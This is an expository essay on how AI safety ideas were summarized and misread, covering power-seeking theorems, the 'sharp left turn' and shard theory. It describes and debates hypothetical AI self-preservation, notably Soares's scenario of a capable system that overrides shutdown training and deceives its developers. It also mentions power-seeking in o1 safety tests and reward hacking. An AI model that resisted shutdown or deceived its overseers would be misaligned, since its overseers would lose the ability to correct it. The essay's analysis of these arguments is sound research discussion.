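In 2023, two people discussed a draft explanation of the theorems for AI Safety Info, a website for newcomers. One said the theorems show only that picking from a range of possible agents will tend to yield power-seeking ones, not the stronger claim that a given agent will probably seek power. Jannes Elstner agreed about Turner's work, but thought the stronger claim had some support from Victoria Krakovna's work extending the theorems towards particular trained agents. One of the two offered to add a short caveat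 to the draft.

The extension is about what share of the goals that would fit an agent's behaviour in training would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. That share grows as the agent gives more weight to the future. This addresses the gap between the reward and the goal an agent learns, but only if the agent has learned one of the goals that fit its training behaviour. A critic doubted that the results applied to language models and thought talk of a "training-compatible goal set" would encourage wrong ideas about what networks learn.

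*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would be useful for most goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. The 2019 theorem supports a version of the first claim. The second also depends on an agent's goals and how it makes decisions, which researchers can investigate by testing trained systems.

People can read too much into such tests in much the same way. In 2024, a writer said safety tests of OpenAI's o1 model showed that alignment problems of the kind Yudkowsky had described were "here, and inevitable". Turner objected that the model had sought power to achieve a goal it had been given, and that its prompt had told it to achieve that goal "at all cost". He argued that showing the behaviour was inevitable would at least require testing the model without that instruction.

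## The sharp left turn, from 2022

The *sharp left turn* is a hypothetical point at which an AI system starts to work very well in areas far outside its training. Nate Soares of MIRI introduced the name on LessWrong in June 2022, in *A central AI alignment problem*. He used it for the gain in ability, and predicted that the system's alignment would fail at the same time. Some later accounts treated the gain and the failure as one event, and most left out his reasons for expecting the failure.

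Soares split the post off from a longer one that Rob Bensinger helped him write, and Bensinger rearranged some pieces and added text. "I'm not terribly happy with it," Soares wrote at the top, but he thought it was better than nothing.

### Soares's argument

Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue an objective that the staff describe in English. They also learn not to strip-mine the Minecraft world, and to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. They answer moral questions as well as any other kind, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy.

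Then one system becomes capable far beyond its training. It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, but its shutdown training no longer works. The AI now tries to stay on, and it will deceive the staff if that helps.

To explain why one lesson survives and the other doesn't, Soares compares good thinking to an *attractor*, like a valley that a ball rolls into from many starting points. He argues that different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every fact about sharing apples.

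But the attractor has a "free parameter", the AI's goal. The same methods of reasoning would help someone cure a disease or spread it. Soares sees no similarly strong attractor that would pull the goal towards what the developers want.

The argument so far would leave the AI's goal wherever training happened to put it. Soares also argues that greater ability will undo training that seemed to have worked. By the instrumental convergence thesis, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to survive. OpenMind's shutdown training has produced something like a set of reflexes, which a capable system will weigh against the benefits of staying on. Soares expects the system to override them, just as people stop making their old mistakes in sums once they understand arithmetic. Training more such reflexes wouldn't help, because the system would override them for the same reason.

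Readers questioned several of these steps in the comments. One accepted that accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals might share a deep structure, but asked why an AI should acquire both at about the same time. The reader drew an analogy to matter and energy, which are also the same thing at a deep level. Someone before the industrial revolution could have argued from this that people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. That prediction would have been wrong, because making that much matter takes far more energy than anyone can generate.

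Another commenter suspected that values also have an attractor, and a stronger one than capabilities do. On this view, a network that learns from complex rewards develops different values for different situations. To act consistently, it has to weigh those values against each other, much as moral philosophers do. If many kinds of training led to the same way of weighing values, the network's goal would be more constrained than Soares thinks. The commenter admitted that this was only an outline of an argument they still had to make properly.

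### The comparison with human evolution

Soares's main illustration is the human species. Natural selection favours *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly how well an individual's genes spread, including through relatives. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment this spread their genes. They couldn't have reasoned about fitness. Humans can, but understanding fitness didn't make us adopt it as our goal, and we invented condoms. Our abilities carried over to new problems much better. People landed on the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

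In a footnote, Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but don't want to rewire their brains so that they enjoy a meal only to the extent that it helps them reproduce.

Soares also uses humans as an example to argue that the change could be abrupt. He says humans broke sharply with earlier trends. With our machines, we far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and the weight we can carry. This is his answer to some people who expect that before any AI could threaten the world, a government or some other large body would have a slightly weaker AI that could keep it in check.

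Soares means a leap to "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous". A reader could easily mistake this for *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI repeatedly uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. Soares denies in another footnote that he means this. He says it is one way to take a sharp left turn, but that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to understand or control their own minds.

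It is harder to tell whether the turn has to be sudden. Soares writes that capabilities "leap forward" and that alignment fails "in the same stroke", and the name also suggests speed. But his argument about attractors doesn't require a sudden turn, because a system that moved slowly toward an attractor would end up in the same place.

Soares gives reasons for his prediction in the post, but says that he is summarizing his point "flatly" instead of arguing for it. He also warns that success with current systems shouldn't reassure anyone, because he expects AI to get better at various tests of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. Asked whether this makes his view unfalsifiable, he answers that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might too, though he can't say in advance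 what those thresholds are. He concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

### Three claims

The first careful restatement appeared on 12 August 2022. Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, called it their "current distillation" and a work in progress. Vika is the username of Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind. They divided the idea into three claims:

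1. Capabilities will generalize far, to many domains.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition.
3. Humans won't be able to prevent the transition or align the AI through it.

Krakovna and colleagues listed two optional claims under the first. One is that abilities in different domains will all generalize at the same time, and the other is that they will do so in an abrupt "phase transition" instead of continuously. Either would make the danger worse, but the scenario doesn't depend on them. Soares hadn't separated his core claim from how fast the change would happen. The distillation fixes this, so a reader can doubt the suddenness and still take the rest seriously.

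Krakovna and colleagues conveyed the mechanism less well. They wrote that general intelligence may have a "core", meaning the most effective way of updating beliefs and choosing actions, and that alignment has no simple core. This resembles Soares's claim that general intelligence has an attractor and alignment doesn't, but they took it from a list of arguments that Yudkowsky had published that June and gave each half one line. They didn't describe the goal as a free parameter or explain how an incentive to survive would defeat shutdown training. They left the mechanisms for the second claim to a later post.

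Krakovna and colleagues wrote much more than Soares about how capabilities might jump. An AI could write documents to itself, so that its knowledge grows without further training, as human culture grows without changes to our genes. It could come across a faster way of thinking, so that it does a week's worth of thought with the computation it used to need for a day's. Or many of its skills could depend on one missing ability, such as understanding its own situation, and all become useful once it has that. None of these ideas is in Soares's post, but Krakovna and colleagues presented them as their own proposals, so they added to his idea without misrepresenting him.

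The second claim also differs slightly from the original. The phrase "worked previously" suggests that the techniques had succeeded and then stopped, whereas Soares thought the turn would reveal that the system's alignment had been shallow all along. Both versions would lead a reader who believed them to look for new techniques to use after a certain point, but Soares's would also lead them to doubt the earlier successes.

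Krakovna later said that she still endorsed the breakdown, and that writing it had helped her understand the threat model "better (or at all)". Since she worked in the field professionally, this suggests that the original was very hard to follow. In the same comment, she wrote that the sharp left turn seemed to be a special case of a broader threat model that needs the first and third claims but neither of the optional ones.

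### Shorter versions

The Alignment Forum's tag page defines a sharp left turn in one sentence, as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains during training while its earlier alignment properties don't. The definition leaves out speed and mechanism, which is understandable at that length. But it also changes the term's meaning by including the failure of alignment, which Soares had predicted would happen when the turn came.

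AISafety.info's *What is the "sharp left turn"?*, an answer for newcomers, shows the effect. It defines the turn as capabilities generalizing further than alignment, but its last paragraph describes how an AI with beneficial goals might preserve them as it "goes through" the turn and come out aligned. This is a contradiction, because under that definition an AI whose alignment kept up with its capabilities never took a sharp left turn. Soares can discuss keeping a system aligned through the turn without contradicting himself.

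AISafety.info's answer follows the three claims in the distillation by Krakovna and colleagues, and its first claim still presents an abrupt transition as only a possibility. Its third claim, however, treats the transition as fast. Krakovna and colleagues had said that humans might not notice the transition, because it was too fast or because they weren't paying attention, or might notice it but fail to make progress in time. AISafety.info says the transition happens "too quickly" for humans to notice it or make progress in time. A newcomer would reasonably conclude that a slow transition would be safe, or at least that it wouldn't count as a sharp left turn.

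LongtermWiki, the machine-written wiki that had dropped a condition from the power-seeking theorem, went further. Its report *Sharp Left Turn*, which cites evidence from 2024 and 2025, credits Krakovna with three testable claims, but it gives the first as "Capabilities Generalize Discontinuously" and omits the word "optional". The list under that heading still has a separate sub-claim about a phase transition, which now repeats the heading, so a careful reader could notice that something is wrong without checking the source.

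| Account | Why capabilities spread | Why alignment fails | Does it have to be sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Many kinds of training lead to the same good methods | Nothing similar fixes the goal, and incentives defeat safety training | Unclear |
| Krakovna and colleagues | A "core" of general intelligence, with several new mechanisms | No simple core for alignment | No |
| Alignment Forum tag | No reason given | No reason given | No |
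| AISafety.info | New "emergent properties" | Old techniques don't suit the new version | Yes, through the third claim |
| LongtermWiki | Universal principles | Each domain needs its own alignment training | Yes, in the first claim |

The error may come from the version of the distillation that Krakovna also posted on her own blog. According to a copy kept by LongtermWiki, that version opens by calling the turn "a possible rapid increase" in capabilities. A model that gave the opening more weight than the list of claims could have produced the wiki's heading. The heading is also closer to Soares's language about leaps than the distillation is, but it misstates what Krakovna claimed.

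How the idea is summarized changes which evidence seems to matter. Researchers disagree about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from how people score the models. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit improves from 90% to 99%, its success on whole answers rises from about 35% to about 90%, even though the model has not changed abruptly. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, Schaeffer's argument would count only against an optional claim. LongtermWiki gives a 40–50% chance that no sharp left turn ever happens, and it lists two conditions for that outcome, one of which is that such jumps are artifacts of measurement.

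That estimate has no source. The wiki's creator has said that language models write all of it, and that a percentage without a citation "might well be a guess by Claude". The report also quotes Krakovna as finding the original "a bit vague". That phrase is in neither the forum version of her distillation nor her later comment on it, though she may have used it elsewhere.

The substituted mechanism is probably a worse mistake than the heading. In the wiki's account, capabilities transfer automatically, while alignment requires separate training in each domain. This resembles Soares's asymmetry, but it implies that the remedy is to train for alignment in more domains. OpenMind had already done that, with games, simulations and a variety of moral dilemmas. In Soares's story, the training fails because a capable system has a reason to override it. One report can't show how often machine-written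 summaries make such mistakes, but other studies have tried to measure this.

### Complaints and corrections

In a review comment on Soares's post, headed *Sharp Left Turn*, the commenter says they were often surprised during the previous year by people in the field who had read the post and "completely missed" the part about why alignment breaks. The complaint fits the retellings above. But the commenter refers to "Nate's post" and to what "some people at MIRI" understand, so the comment isn't by Soares and isn't a correction in the sense used here.

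Its explanation also differs slightly from his. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of habits that together pursue some goal. Gradient descent then favours the parts that are best at achieving goals, or moves the network to a more coherent way of working, because either change improves performance. Nothing in this process preserves the goal the loose collection was pursuing. This explains the free parameter clearly but leaves out the incentive to survive. The writer admits to not understanding the problem well, and says the post may simply be badly written for a general reader.

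Soares has corrected other misreadings, including one in the 2022 post itself. Many people think he is pessimistic because he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult as a technical problem. He calls this "flatly false". He thinks alignment is about as hard as other scientific problems that people have solved, and he is pessimistic because almost nobody is working on the central parts.

The post also said that aiming an AI at anything at all is harder than deciding where to aim it. Some readers took this to mean that any practical AI will have a tidy "goal slot", and that the hard part is getting the right goal into it. He later wrote that he expects the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no such slot. What they end up doing, he thought, will depend on how they sort out their inner conflicts. A full superintelligence would probably have settled on a goal,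 but by then it wouldn't let anyone change it.

He suspected the same misunderstanding in replies to his "diamond maximizer" problem, which asks how to build an AI that cleanly pursues diamonds. People kept suggesting training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations.

Soares, who originated the idea, is correcting a mistake that his own wording encouraged. In 2022 he called the goal a parameter, which suggests a single setting that somebody could adjust. The clarification also makes his prediction harder to picture. In the OpenMind story the AI seems to have one goal and to protect it, whereas the later account describes a muddle that gradually turns into an agent with a goal. Soares allows for both by saying that it will usually be reasonable to talk about even a muddled AI as if it had an objective, if it is good at steering events. As of October 2026,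 no public comment by him on the distillation, the newcomers' answer or the wiki report has turned up.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, one of the people behind shard theory, criticized the comparison with evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that humans leapt ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies, because only its genes pass to the next generation. Humans got around this by passing on knowledge through culture.

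Pope estimates what that was worth. If a brain makes two small updates a second, then over a 20-year generation it makes about 1.2 billion, while evolution makes one. Suppose that only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in the culture:

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000 lasting updates for each step of evolution

Culture therefore advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes, even if individual brains improved smoothly the whole time. AI developers have no comparable gain left to make, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. To repeat evolution's leap, they would have to do something Pope compares to using landmines as hubcaps: build an inner learner whose training signal didn't include human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

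He also rejects the example of condoms. The example would be a warning if evolution had trained one system in the ancestral environment and then moved it to the modern one. But each person learns from scratch, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs on different data, and it isn't surprising that they want different things.

Pope still thinks that rapid progress is possible, either because AIs help with AI research or because they gather their own training data, but he expects alignment to survive it. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance, except for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. He suggests testing randomly chosen pairs from the 88 possible, but he reports no results from such tests, so this is a forecast too.

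Pope's essay is a strong objection to the evolutionary comparison, but it leaves out the rest of the case. He describes his opponents as expecting an inner process that gains abilities faster than gradient descent can supply them. That is closer to the distillation, with its AI that writes documents to itself, than to Soares's attractor. Pope attributes this view to "arguments for the sharp left turn" in general, so he doesn't misquote Soares. But he asks why anyone should consider the claim without the evolutionary analogy, and Soares had given a reason, that many kinds of training teach the same methods without determining the goal. Someone who knew the idea only from Pope would think that refuting the analogy was enough to refute the idea.

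His 88 experiments wouldn't settle the matter for Soares either, because Soares had already said he expected alignment to look good before the sharp left turn.

### Byrnes's redefinition

Two years later, Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach us much about it. But he thinks Pope explained only part of human progress, which requires people to select good ideas and keep building on them as well as pass them on.

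Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. AI systems can do something similar in chess or formal proof, where a program checks every result. Most subjects have no such checker, so people rely on their sense of whether ideas fit together, which improves with practice. Byrnes judged that publicly available AI models didn't yet combine all three ingredients to any significant degree, though he joked that his information was several hours old.

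He replaces evolution with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to spread their genes, so she gives them a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, tests the design in ancient Africa and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Her creatures still have the drives she installed, but they have invented options she never considered.

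This avoids Pope's main objection, because Ev sets up a learning process much as an AI developer does. But the story doesn't show whether alignment survived in the human case. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that it did, at least so far, since people still have children and there are a great many of us. Byrnes replies that this depends on what Ev wanted, which the story doesn't specify, and he claims only that she would have been surprised.

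Byrnes explains the failure differently from Soares, saying that the AI's own discoveries create situations its training never covered. In his summary of what Soares and Yudkowsky meant, reality corrects false beliefs and bad plans but not bad goals. This keeps the idea that no attractor pulls an AI toward good goals. The summary leaves out the incentive to avoid shutdown, so a reader might expect a capable AI to develop strange new wants without expecting it to resist its developers.

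The review also includes the opposite claim, which Byrnes attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. The argument is that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against one, so people could teach an AI preferences about things that nobody can do yet. Byrnes points out that this assumes the AI is robustly motivated to respect those preferences, which Soares's side doubts. Much then depends on whether people stay involved as the AI makes discoveries, and Byrnes is mostly pessimistic about that.

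In a discussion of the review, he said that by "sharp left turn" he meant the transition from AI without open-ended autonomous learning to AI with it, not making models larger or having AIs do AI research. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

Byrnes's version partly restores Soares's meaning, because it treats the turn as a change in ability and so lets people ask whether alignment will survive it. It also makes a new claim, because Soares spoke of general intelligence and didn't single out this kind of learning. Byrnes's version is easier to check against real systems, and he describes it as what he is "calling" the turn rather than as Soares's definition.

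He doesn't think it has to happen overnight either. He guesses that it will be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, and that people will waste that time. A commenter who had read the review still said the phrase "sharp left turn" made them picture something getting out of control overnight.

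## Shard theory, from 2022

*Shard theory* is an account of how rewards shape what a learner comes to value. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed it in 2022, mainly to describe humans, but with AI in mind. Earlier sections covered Pope's criticism of the sharp left turn and Turner's criticism of his own theorem about power-seeking. Unusually, the first overview of shard theory came out before its central essay. Some critics think the theory was too vague for a summary to distort.

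### The baby and the juice

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out the theory in *Shard Theory*, a series of LessWrong posts that began in July. Pope and Turner posted the central essay on 4 September. It starts from three assumptions about the brain:

1. The cortex starts out mostly random at the local level. Genes may fix its large-scale layout, but a person has to learn most of the circuits.
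2. The brain constantly predicts what it will experience next and learns from its mistakes. In this way it builds a model of the world.
3. An inborn reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to a reward, so that they become more likely in similar situations.

Pope and Turner infer from the first assumption, for instance, that genes can't directly give anyone a fear of death, because the genome doesn't determine where in the brain the concept of death will form.

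The main example is a baby with an inborn circuit that produces a reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to sip from a pouch of apple juice, and the reward makes her more likely to reach for a pouch she can see. At first this is only a reflex. Later, when she has a rough model of the room, she happens to turn round while there is juice behind her, and drinks it. The reward now also makes her more likely to turn round when she believes there is juice behind her.

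A *shard* is a bundle of learned influences on decisions, all formed by similar rewards. It is strongest in situations like those in which it formed. The baby has other shards too. If she keeps switching between the juice and a friendly adult, she reaches neither, so she learns to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner picture the shards as bidding for the plans they favour.

The juice-shard bids for plans that lead to juice rather than plans that lead to reward, because the reward strengthened thoughts about juice. Pope and Turner use this to explain why people usually don't want to *wirehead*, meaning to stimulate their own reward circuits directly. An adult who loves juice can predict that she would drink less of it with a wire in her brain, so her juice-shard bids against getting one.

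Pope and Turner called the story of the baby "highly specific mechanistic speculation" and warned that they would leave out the hedges for brevity, so a sentence copied from it sounds more certain than they were. They also admitted to gaps. Many people take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but prefer $505 in 366 days to $500 in 365. Pope and Turner suspected that immediate and distant offers activate different shards, but could not satisfactorily explain why. They had also found an experiment on pigeons that seemed to contradict their account of why people stick with a losing course of action.

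### Reward as a chisel

The best-known post in the series, *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), argues that what a trained AI agent tries to get (its "optimization target") will probably not be reward, at least not primarily. Turner also argues that developers should think of reward as more like a chisel than a statement of what they want, because each reward changes the network a little.

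Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led the robot to the bin, which was probably something about rubbish. Later the robot learns that if it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again. Turner sees no reason why it would want that, because it cares about tidying up and would tidy up less if it came to care about the button.

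One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, like reaching something red in the maze where every door was red.

He hedged the argument in several places. He thought some people do care about reward for its own sake, and expected AI systems to care about it to a lesser degree. He had not yet analysed what happens when developers apply reinforcement learning to a base model.

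Turner has also revised the post. In November 2022, he withdrew a statement that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, which isn't true of every algorithm. In September 2023, he added a note that the post is about "the model-free policy gradient setting", where algorithms don't require a network to predict the results of its actions. But the body of the post still says the key lessons probably apply more generally. Before September 2023, anyone who applied the post to reinforcement learning as a whole was reporting it accurately.

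### An overview before the essay

Udell (2022) published *Shard Theory: An Overview* in August, several weeks before the central essay. He was part of the group working on the theory and wrote the overview during a training programme for alignment researchers, with feedback from Pope and Turner. Pope and Turner later complained that the name had become "overloaded" because no standard public document defined it.

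Udell explains the basic mechanism in much the same way, with a lollipop in place of the juice, but he gives large shards a much more active role. In his account, they scheme against each other and bargain, for example when someone turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more selfish there. He also describes shards as what a utility function looks like in a mind too small to hold a complete one. If the shards bargained perfectly, the person would behave roughly as if they were maximizing a single utility function.

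Turner questioned this in a comment because he thought a ranking of all possible worlds assumed too much. The September essay goes further and treats values and utility functions as different types of thing. Values bid for and against options and change with the situation, whereas a utility function grades outcomes the same way in every situation. Someone who had read only the overview would think that shard theory explains how people approximate utility maximizers, when its originators offered it as an alternative to that picture. This isn't a clear case of fidelity loss, since the overview was written before the essay.

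Turner liked the overview but worried that it went too fast for newcomers, calling it more "shard theory 201" than "101". He also wanted to add that the theory rules some things out. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, volunteers followed orders to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Turner's explanation is that a man in a lab coat activates shards formed by past rewards for obeying parents and teachers. If people became unusually obedient around chihuahuas, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

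The September essay makes the same point with an invented claim that sunflowers make people timid. According to the essay, no history of rewards would produce such a shard, so the theory predicts that it doesn't exist. A reader objected that you could easily make up a history, for example that something had made the person timid about nature and that sunflowers symbolized nature to them. The objection is a good one, because nobody has a full record of the rewards in a person's life, so it is hard to show that a proposed history is wrong.

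In October, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner was then working, published *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), which explains the theory in a short paragraph. Its example is a person whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles, which strengthens thoughts such as "deciding to hang out with the friend". The summary keeps the theory's main claim but presents this example as straightforward, whereas Pope and Turner had offered a smile detector only as one possible mechanism and added in a footnote that they thought friendship really developed differently.

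### Miller's objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller published a critique on 20 October 2022. He argued that many human values are highly *heritable*, meaning that genetic differences account for much of the variation between people. He thought this contradicted a theory in which people learn their values from scratch. He also cited evidence that genes influence *myelination*, the insulation of nerve fibres, throughout the cortex, and said that this "directly contradicts" the first assumption.

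Turner thanked Miller for the references but said he had misunderstood the assumption. Genes can affect which areas get more insulation without specifying a circuit for recognizing dogs or for deciding how boldly to flirt. The essay supports Turner here. Miller quoted its sentence about most circuits being "learned from scratch", but his critique left out the condition in the next sentence, that genes can control the brain's large-scale layout but not its local connections.

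Heritability is still a fair challenge. In the discussion of the September essay, someone pointed out that political attitudes are heritable, although no gene contains the concept of a political party. The reply was that mathematical ability is also heritable but probably isn't hard-coded. Genes might make some brain regions learn faster, or change the pattern of their initial random wiring. Values could then be both heritable and learned. But two learners with the same rewards could also end up with different values, so an AI might need some of the same inborn settings as people before similar rewards gave it similar values.

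Miller questioned how much the theory needed its first assumption. Turner agreed that the account of how shards form could hold without it, but he would trust the account less in that case because he would wonder what else evolution had built into us.

In the discussion under Miller's critique, a claim also became stronger as people repeated it. Pope and Turner had written that people "usually" don't want to wirehead. A commenter praised the theory for explaining how humans "were able to avoid wireheading". Miller then objected to a theory that "predicts the impossibility" of it, and pointed to the billions of people who spend hours on social media and video games. He was also using the word to mean any pleasure that distracts people from survival and reproduction, while the commenter meant only electrodes in the brain.

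### Chan's nine theses

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside Pope and Turner's group, published a summary for readers who already knew some machine learning. He found the existing introductions long-winded and turned the theory into nine claims, here in slightly simpler words:

1. Agents are made of shards.
2. Shards mostly care about things in the agent's model of the world, and not about sensations or reward.
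3. Shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what a trained agent pursues.
5. Agentic shards will seize power.
6. An agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences, and little on the design of its network.
7. Developers can reliably shape an agent's values by varying when they reward it.
8. "Goal misgeneralization" is not a problem for AI alignment.
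9. The theory describes human values well.

Chan explained each claim and gave his own opinion of it in a separate part of the post. This makes the post easy to check, because readers can tell his summary from his criticism. He had talked to Turner several times but warned that he was probably misrepresenting the group in places.

| | Pope and Turner | Udell | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable shards are | Mostly as simple as a thermostat, though some can plan | Small ones are reflexes, and large ones scheme and bargain | Most don't plan, but the ones that pursue goals will end up in control |
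| Shards and utility functions | Different types of thing | Shards are a utility function in a form that fits a limited mind | An agent made of shards shouldn't be modelled as maximizing one |
| Consequences for alignment | Mostly left for later posts | Partial success is possible and worth a great deal | Developers can learn to produce the values they want |

The fifth thesis is stronger than anything in the September essay. Pope and Turner wrote that someone might skip the sweets aisle because shards capable of planning keep the sweet-shard from being activated. Udell wrote that agentic shards would "completely route around" simpler ones that got in their way. In Chan's version, the agentic shards end up in charge, because a shard that is never activated is never reinforced and slowly loses influence. This is a reasonable extension, and other posts by the group may have suggested it, but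 in the essay the planning shards only prevail in a decision about where to shop.

The eighth thesis, as Chan means it, is that goal misgeneralization needn't be treated as a separate problem. If developers understood how rewards form values, they could use an imperfect reward function and still produce an agent with good values. Someone who read only the heading could take it to mean that trained agents won't pursue the wrong goals, but Chan explains under the fourth thesis that shard theorists expect goal misgeneralization to be widespread.

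Nate Soares offered Chan $3,000 for the post. He said he might give $1,000 to $10,000 for other distillations he liked, though he promised nothing. He also suggested three additions: a one-sentence version of each thesis at the top, a tweet-length version of the whole theory, and a list of the assumptions the plan's success depends on. Chan thought the table of contents already served as the short version, but added the nine theses to the summary at the top when Soares asked again.

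Soares hoped that writing the short versions would force an author to find the key ideas, and it may well do that. But readers in a hurry now see the heading about goal misgeneralization before its explanation, and some will stop there. The prize also isn't evidence that the summary was accurate, because Soares was a critic of shard theory, not one of its originators.

### Rival theories as background

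Chan compared shard theory with other accounts of how minds work to show what was new about it. Two of the people whose accounts he described objected.

One was Steven Byrnes, whose model divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a smaller, mostly inborn part that steers it. Chan wrote that the inborn part of this model contains complex drives such as disgust and awe, whereas shard theory allows only rewards, learning algorithms and a few simple reactions to be inborn. Byrnes called this "confused", because he more or less agreed with the claim meant to distinguish shard theory from his model. In his view, the facial reaction of disgust is inborn, but people learn the concept of disgust and most of the situations that trigger the reaction, though bad tastes and smells may trigger it directly. In a note added to his post, Chan said his description was imprecise and linked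 to Byrnes's reply.

The other objection came from Kaj Sotala, who had written a series of posts describing the mind as a collection of *subagents*. Chan had contrasted shards, which might be inactive most of the time, with subagents that each pursue a goal rationally. Sotala replied that his subagents could be inactive most of the time too, and that some only carried out habits. They sent competing bids to a mechanism that chose between them, partly by reinforcement learning. Chan, who had based his description of subagents on other people's models, apologized for not reviewing Sotala's posts and agreed that they had a lot in common with shard theory. But he still thought "habitual subagents" was an odd phrase, because an agent is supposed to have goals. Sotala said he had drifted towards words like "subsystems" for the same reason.

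In both replies, the originator of a theory corrects Chan's description of it. Neither theory was the subject of Chan's post, so someone checking the nine theses against Pope and Turner's essays wouldn't have found the errors. The errors also affect what readers believe about shard theory, which looks more original if related theories seem more different from it than they are.

### Does training select for reward-seeking?

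The longest argument under Chan's post is about whether the fourth thesis is true. Chan agreed that agents don't always pursue reward, but thought that assuming they do worked well as a first approximation. As developers train AI on more kinds of task, fewer things will accompany reward in all of them. An agent that pursues something else will sometimes miss reward, so training should favour agents that pursue reward directly.

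Byrnes pointed out that developers don't want this to happen and will try to design their training to avoid it. People who have never taken cocaine avoid it because they predict they would become addicted, and an AI might avoid temptation in the same way. Chan replied that developers must still judge their systems by some measure, and that keeping the systems that do well on it selects for that measure too.

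Turner rejected the form of the argument. A wolf with a sniper rifle would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, he wrote, but evolution hasn't produced one, because no series of mutations leads to one. To predict what selection will produce, you have to know what changes are available. A later reply, evidently also by Turner, gives the example of a computer game in which 300 precise moves trigger a glitch worth a million points. An agent that never stumbles on those moves never gets the reward, so training can't strengthen them. The reply also argues that agents often fail to maximize reward even in training.

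By the end of the exchange, Chan's and Turner's views looked closer than they had at first. Chan thought reward-seeking was quite likely by default but "nowhere near inevitable". A comment that also appears to be Turner's gives a probability of about 2–5% that agents will act mainly on something very close to reward, and about 60% that they will care about reward to some extent for its own sake. Chan had summarized Turner's position correctly before disagreeing with it.

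### Was there a theory to distort?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote that he felt frustrated whenever shard theory came up, because it is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He saw it mostly as a new way of saying what many machine learning researchers already assume, that networks are collections of *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. He thought its advocates were so keen to refute the picture of a rational maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question, which is how simple heuristics combine into an agent with goals. Another commenter agreed that the theory doesn't explain how a crude rule like "if there's a diamond nearby, go to it" develops into shards that negotiate like rational agents.

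Turner accepted that there was a substantial gap but denied that he was ignoring the question. He had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. Some people had told him that everybody already knew all this, or that they had invented it themselves, although he didn't think they understood it. He also corrected Ngo's comparison to "a set of heuristics", which suggested to him many shallow statistical rules working side by side. He meant heuristics that link together and gradually build up intelligence. By then he preferred experiments to theory, and he thought his study of a maze-solving network had found evidence of several shards for different situations.

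Others thought the theory was clear enough but not new. A reviewer on LessWrong judged most of its claims at least roughly true, but said that almost none of the true ones were original and that the new vocabulary made earlier research harder to find. Another reader quoted an account of how a lamprey, a jawless fish, decides what to do. Different regions of its brain send out competing "bids" for actions such as mating and fleeing, and the structure that receives them picks the strongest.

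Chan's post supports part of Ngo's complaint. He could find no precise definition of a shard, no procedure for locating one in a network, and no specific claim about what form the bids take or how the planner adds them up. Because the theory leaves these details open, two summaries can describe shards very differently without either being clearly wrong. But other parts of the theory were definite enough to misread. Miller got the first assumption wrong, as reading one more sentence of the essay shows.

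### Reasoning models and reward hacking

Later writers have tried to break the theory into smaller parts, and one set out to reduce it to "atomic claims". Chan's version has remained in use. A more recent forum post used his nine theses to define shard theory, and suggested re-evaluating the theory now that many language models write out their reasoning before they answer.

One participant had long objected that an agentic shard would eventually take control and make the rest of the theory irrelevant. Chan listed that takeover as one of the theory's own claims, so the participant was no longer sure whether it was an objection. The September essay wouldn't have caused this confusion, because it contains no prediction of a takeover.

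Another participant thought the theory described current language models fairly well, since they don't maximize anything and don't treat reward as their target. But that participant expected more intelligent systems to reflect on their goals and become more coherent, and considered the theory "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to those systems.

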